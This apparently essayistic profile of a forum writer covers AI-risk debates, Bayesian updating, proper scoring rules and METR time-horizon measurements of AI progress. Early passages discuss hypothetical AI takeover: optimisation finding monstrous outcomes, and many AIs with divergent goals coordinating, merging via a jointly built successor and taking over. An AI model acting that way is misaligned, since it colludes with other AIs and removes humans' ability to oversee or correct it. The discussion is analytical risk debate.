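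Fernandez and Erdil never agreed about rare errors. Fernandez said he would be "pretty happy" if only one in a million of a superintelligence's actions were a mistake, because he had started out thinking there was a 70 per cent chance that it would aim at a world with no value. Erdil objected that many such systems would be making many decisions, and a single error might be disastrous. Erdil's objection depends on how much damage one action can do before anyone reverses it, which an error rate doesn't measure.

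Erdil also disliked Grace's talk of values being close together or far apart, as if one number could capture the difference. Fernandez suggested a number. Let *U* be his own measure of how good a world is, and *V* someone else's. Then take the world that is best by each measure, and compare the two by his own:

distance from *U* to *V* = *U*(best world by *U*) − *U*(best world by *V*)

Both men expected even their own values to be a large distance apart. If so, a large distance can't be what makes an AI dangerous, because every other person's values would then be catastrophic too. Fernandez later suggested a more useful picture, in which possible values form nested layers like an onion. In the innermost layers, an AI's values differ from his, but the world still ends up better than it would have been without the AI. Further out is a layer where the two outcomes are equally good, and beyond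 that, building the AI was a mistake. Grace's face argument gives a reason to think an AI's values are more likely to fall inside that boundary, if the AI has learned what people value and not just what they approve of.

### Soares and the most face-like image

Soares had replied to the face argument on Twitter by asking people to wake him "when the allegedly maximally face-like image looks human". Fernandez told Erdil that the reply had "pretty much killed it", and explained the point on LessWrong because he didn't expect Soares to.

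The faces came from a pair of neural networks. One generates images, and the other, the discriminator, tries to tell them from photographs. If a programmer freezes the discriminator and searches for the image it rates most face-like, the result is usually a mess that scores highly because of the discriminator's flaws. Fernandez argued that a model of human values could similarly recognise ordinary good outcomes and still give its highest score to something monstrous.

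Other LessWrong users disagreed. One pointed out that the most probable output of a face generator is a normal face, and posted an example. Another thought that Soares had answered a claim Grace never made. She had argued that a learned model doesn't leave out anything important, and a model can meet that standard even if a determined search can fool it.

Both sides were right that drawing a typical example from a learned model gives a face, while searching for the example it scores highest tends to give rubbish. Erdil had seen the same thing in a talk on protein design, where a search for the protein that a trained classifier rated highest produced "garbage". For AI risk, the crux is whether powerful systems will act more like a model generating typical examples or more like the search. Fernandez expected them to act more like the search eventually. He thought people or their machine-learning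 models would produce general "consequentialists", systems that choose actions for their results, and that these would take over with goals people were unlikely to be happy with.

So a great deal depends on which goals training tends to produce. In December 2023, Fernandez and Soares published a LessWrong dialogue about what sorts of minds machine learning is likely to find. Fernandez had told Erdil in 2022 that he expected neural networks to have "random different goals", not especially simple ones. His main scenario was that many AIs with different goals would coordinate so closely that they became, in effect, a single AI, rather than that one laboratory would create a godlike AI overnight. He thought the collective's goals would "rhyme" with human ones in places, and that the result would be horrible, though perhaps slightly more charming than a dead universe.

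This is slightly at odds with what Fernandez had said earlier in the same conversation. Erdil had suggested that AIs could merge their goals by building a joint successor that each of them trusted. Fernandez doubted it would be so easy, because large neural networks might understand their own thinking as poorly as people understand theirs. If machine learning was their only way of making a successor, they would have all the alignment problems people have. Erdil thought they might have an advantage, because they would pass their goals to a network much like themselves, through a process they knew had produced them.

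Fernandez was talking about deals between AIs, but his doubt applies equally to Christiano's plan to leave alignment to the next generation of systems. An AI might be much smarter than its makers and want to build a safe successor, but still not know how.

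## Bayesian reasoning, calibration and the measurement of AI progress

Fernandez teaches the kind of reasoning he used when he estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe. At Lighthaven he offered a class called "The Bayesics" for people who had heard of Bayes's theorem but didn't see why it mattered. He promised them a formal and an intuitive understanding of it, and enough practice to do Bayesian updates in their heads.

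The form of the theorem that best suits mental arithmetic uses odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose one person in five has an illness, so the odds are 1:4, and a test comes back positive for 90 per cent of sick people and 30 per cent of healthy ones. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a positive result moves the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of three in seven, or about 43 per cent. People who forget the starting odds tend to guess much higher.

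Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* illustrates the same calculation with red and blue water going over a waterfall, where 90 per cent of the red and 30 per cent of the blue reach the bottom. If only 45 and 15 per cent got there, the pool would be smaller but the mix would be the same. Only the ratios matter, so the calculation is easy to do without paper. A second positive test would triple the odds again, to 9:4 or about 69 per cent, provided that the two tests don't go wrong for the same reasons, which in practice is usually harder to establish than the odds are to calculate.

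### Scores that reward honesty

Fernandez's follow-up class covered calibration and proper scoring rules, under which forecasters expect their best score when they state their true probability. The most obvious rule, which scores players by the probability they gave to the right answer, isn't proper. A player who is 80 per cent sure of one of two answers averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 by saying so but 0.8 by claiming to be certain, so players who want to win will soon claim certainty whenever they have a favourite answer.

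A logarithm fixes this. *The Credence Calibration Game, by CFAR*, a guide to a training game from the Center for Applied Rationality, gives the rule for questions with two possible answers:

points = 100 × log₂(probability given to the right answer ÷ 50%)

A player who says 50 per cent gets nothing either way. For someone who is really 80 per cent sure, the options look like this:

| Stated probability | Points if right | Points if wrong | Average points |
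|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 26 | −32 | 15 |
| 70% | 49 | −74 | 24 |
| 80% | 68 | −132 | 28 |
| 90% | 85 | −232 | 21 |
| 99% | 99 | −564 | −34 |

Honesty does best, and overconfidence costs far more than timidity. Claiming 100 per cent and being wrong costs infinitely many points.

The Brier score, another proper rule, charges the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the average penalty works out as:

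(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The forecaster can't do anything about the second term, and the first disappears only when *q* equals *p*.

These guarantees hold on average. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes football tournaments in the mathematics department at York, where entrants submit probabilities of a win, draw and loss for each match. Over so few matches, luck affects the result as well as skill, and an entrant who cares only about coming first may do better by exaggerating their probabilities.

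Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true, also takes many forecasts to measure. Games help because players learn the answers at once. Fernandez's class played "two lies, a truth, and a probability". The name reverses the party game two truths and a lie, so presumably each player makes three claims, only one of them true, and the other players say how likely each is to be true. A listener with no idea which is true should give each a probability of one third. LessWrong users had already tried similar games. In one, most players lied by changing a small detail of a true story, and listeners ended up looking for signs of lying, a useful skill but not much help in forecasting AI, instead of judging what was plausible.

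### Evidence short of certainty

The update on the medical test took the positive result as certain. In practice someone might have misread it. If the reader is only 80 per cent sure that it was positive, a method named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey averages the two possible conclusions:

new probability of illness = 0.8 × (probability if positive) + 0.2 × (probability if negative)

A positive result implies a probability of 43 per cent and a negative one about 3 per cent, and weighting these by how likely each result is gives 35 per cent. Philosophers call this method Jeffrey conditionalization. It also allows someone to become less sure of the evidence later, whereas ordinary Bayesian updating can never lower a probability that has reached 100 per cent.

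Abram Demski's *Radical Probabilism* describes Jeffrey as uncomfortable with updating to 100 per cent on anything. Demski noted that many LessWrong users already felt the same but did not conclude that they should give up ordinary Bayesian updates. In a later post he pictured a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a prediction market, where a share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true. Hypotheses are traders who try to profit by guessing where prices will go. Evidence that is certain is a judge with unlimited money, who settles a question by buying every share on offer until the price is $1. Uncertain evidence is a judge who has less money or stops buying at a lower price.

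Fernandez chose this post for LessWrong's front-page selection. He was impressed that evidence and hypotheses, which look entirely different in ordinary Bayesian theory, turn out to differ only in degree. He wrote that this moved him "much further" towards thinking radical probabilism would be fruitful, because unfruitful research programmes rarely uncover such deep similarities. This is an informal likelihood ratio, to which he didn't attach a number. The ratio should probably be modest, since a good analogy can make two things look alike without helping anyone to solve a problem. One reader asked whether the theory needed the trading language. Another objected that in philosophy, where no proof ever settles the bets, such a market can rely only on its traders' starting intuitions, so people who start with different ones may never agree.

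### What a goal takes for granted

Another of his notices concerns John Wentworth's *What is the alignment problem*. Wentworth's opening example is a farmer who wants his newest hen to be third in the pecking order. The goal only makes sense because hens form an approximate line, with each pecking those below it. If they pecked one another in circles, there would be no third place. Wentworth argued that most of the work in stating any problem is spelling out the patterns it relies on, and that nobody has done this properly for AI alignment.

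He started with simple cases. A pile of driftwood that fits together into a perfect sphere looks as if something optimised it, and a person can ask whether a sphere is what they wanted. A thermostat is a "basic agent" because it responds to changing conditions in a way that keeps making the room look optimised for one temperature. Fernandez liked the attempt to make progress with this thin notion of agency before addressing a fuller one. He called the post's core point plausible, and thought the hen and similar examples might help someone notice that the patterns LessWrong regulars take for granted are "importantly flawed".

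One reader objected that describing what a system looks as if it is doing leaves out how it does it, which was closer to being the whole problem than a detail for later. Another said that Wentworth's account of human values described desires instead. Someone who stays in bed after the alarm, knowing they will miss the train, desires to stay there but wouldn't say that doing so accords with their values. This second objection also affects Fernandez's formula for the distance between two people's values, which assumes that each person has a single measure of how good a world is. If a person's desires and values can conflict, it isn't obvious which of them the measure should represent.

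### AI progress in hours of human work

"Human-level AI" requires a scale on which both people and machines can be placed, and they are good at such different things that there might not be one. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed measuring tasks by how long they take a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that the models of the time almost always succeeded at tasks that take people under four minutes, but succeeded less than a tenth of the time at tasks of more than about four hours. METR fits a curve to each model's results to find its 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The horizon was about an hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model then available, and the longest horizon achieved by any model had doubled roughly every seven months for six years.

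Fernandez praised METR's measure because it gives vague terms like "human-level AI" a testable meaning. He also thought the seven-month doubling greatly reduced uncertainty about when particular abilities would arrive. He liked that forecasters could predict how many years it will be until models can complete, with a given reliability, tasks that take experts a given number of hours.

A forecast in that format is easy to check. Going from one hour to a 40-hour working week takes log₂ 40, or about 5.3, doublings. At seven months per doubling, that would take 37 months, from March 2025 to the spring of 2028. The increase actually took about 20 months.

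| Model | When METR reported it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | about 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

METR changed its set of tasks over time, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but the pace has clearly picked up. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, a tenfold rise each year.

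METR's own staff didn't expect AI to progress so fast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had underestimated progress before, predicted a record time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March she already thought this much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Even a well-calibrated forecaster should see outcomes in the top fifth of their predicted range one time in five, so this miss means little by itself, but repeated misses in the same direction are better evidence of a problem.

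Fernandez had enjoyed the argument among LessWrong users about whether the trend would steepen. Daniel Kokotajlo thought it had to, because an AI that could reliably do ten-year projects would hardly need years of further progress to manage 160-year ones. He suggested that each doubling might take 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first took seven months, even an infinite number of doublings would take only 70 months in total, so the horizon would become infinite in under six years. The curve would be similar to the runaway one that AI Impacts found in the size of warships.

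The objection was about what counts as a ten-year task. METR times only the people who succeed. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but it would be odd to call that a seven-year task when most mathematicians would never have finished it. Kokotajlo conceded that the discussion had made him less confident in his argument from definitions. The faster doubling since then fits both his prediction and a single change of pace around 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, takes up a sizeable share of computing spending, but METR's November figures show no sign of this yet.

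### How far to trust the measure

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI can work unattended. The people METR times are skilled but new to the job, more like freelancers than staff who know the project. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an AI has even odds of completing every two-hour task. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

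Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty for AI unevenly. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Human time tracks difficulty well enough for the measure to make sense, but an hour of it isn't a fixed unit of difficulty.

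Fernandez hoped that METR would compare the reliability of models with that of human experts in the same field, or with the time people need to become reliable experts in it. This was a good suggestion, because the time horizon accounts for how often the AI fails but not how often people do. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. METR has mostly extended the measure in other ways. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the measure to areas such as self-driving and computer use, where progress was about as fast but the horizons were very different.

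Estimates of how fast time horizons are growing are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. In every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, whereas a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that multiplied every horizon by the same factor would leave the doubling time unchanged, and at the present pace a factor of 2.3 would move the date of any milestone by only about four months. An error that grew with task length would be more serious, and METR has the least data on the longest tasks. Cotra's figure of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

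METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The models did badly on some of the new tasks. METR's researchers found none of the evaluations the models designed for them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

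Demski had anticipated this gap in his post on prediction markets. He argued that current training works well in mathematics, where feedback is good, and less well on questions where the feedback is about as fallible as the reasoning. A week-long horizon is therefore strong evidence about AI's ability to do work that a computer can check, such as most programming, but much weaker evidence about its ability to choose a research direction, which matters a great deal for how soon AI can take over AI research.

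### Rules for people who reason

Fernandez advised people to read the Sequences, but said that in absorbing their habits and tastes he had "accidentally killed some parts of the animal that I am" and become a bit less kind to people very unlike himself. He was still glad overall. He also posted a comic poem on the forum that is sympathetic to that animal side. In it, fools and pranksters warn that without them everyone would lose "an inch of slack per generation" to the busybodies.

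On the Effective Altruism Forum, Fernandez joined an argument about what effective altruists should learn from a crime, which he didn't name. He agreed that no ethical system stops all its followers from doing terrible things. But some have better records than others, he wrote, and members of a movement should notice if their own side tends towards a particular kind of wrongdoing. He thought Catholics, especially those with any control over the church, should spend some time thinking about priests who abuse children. He thought only the people who committed the crime should feel guilty, but everyone else should give some thought to making another one less likely.

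His main recommendation was that more effective altruists should read what the Sequences say about ethical injunctions. These are rules, such as not committing fraud, that a person keeps even when they conclude that breaking them would do more good. The case for them rests on calibration. People easily persuade themselves that what benefits them is right, so an argument for fraud that seems convincing is probably wrong.

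He didn't say how common such crimes are in comparable movements, which readers would need to know to judge how much this one should change their minds. He also told the person he was answering that their advice was hard to reconcile with "heroic responsibility", a LessWrong ideal under which people are responsible for how things turn out and can't excuse a bad outcome by saying they did their duty. That ideal also conflicts with his own recommendation, because someone who feels responsible for every outcome will more often think that breaking a rule is justified, and so will need the injunctions more.
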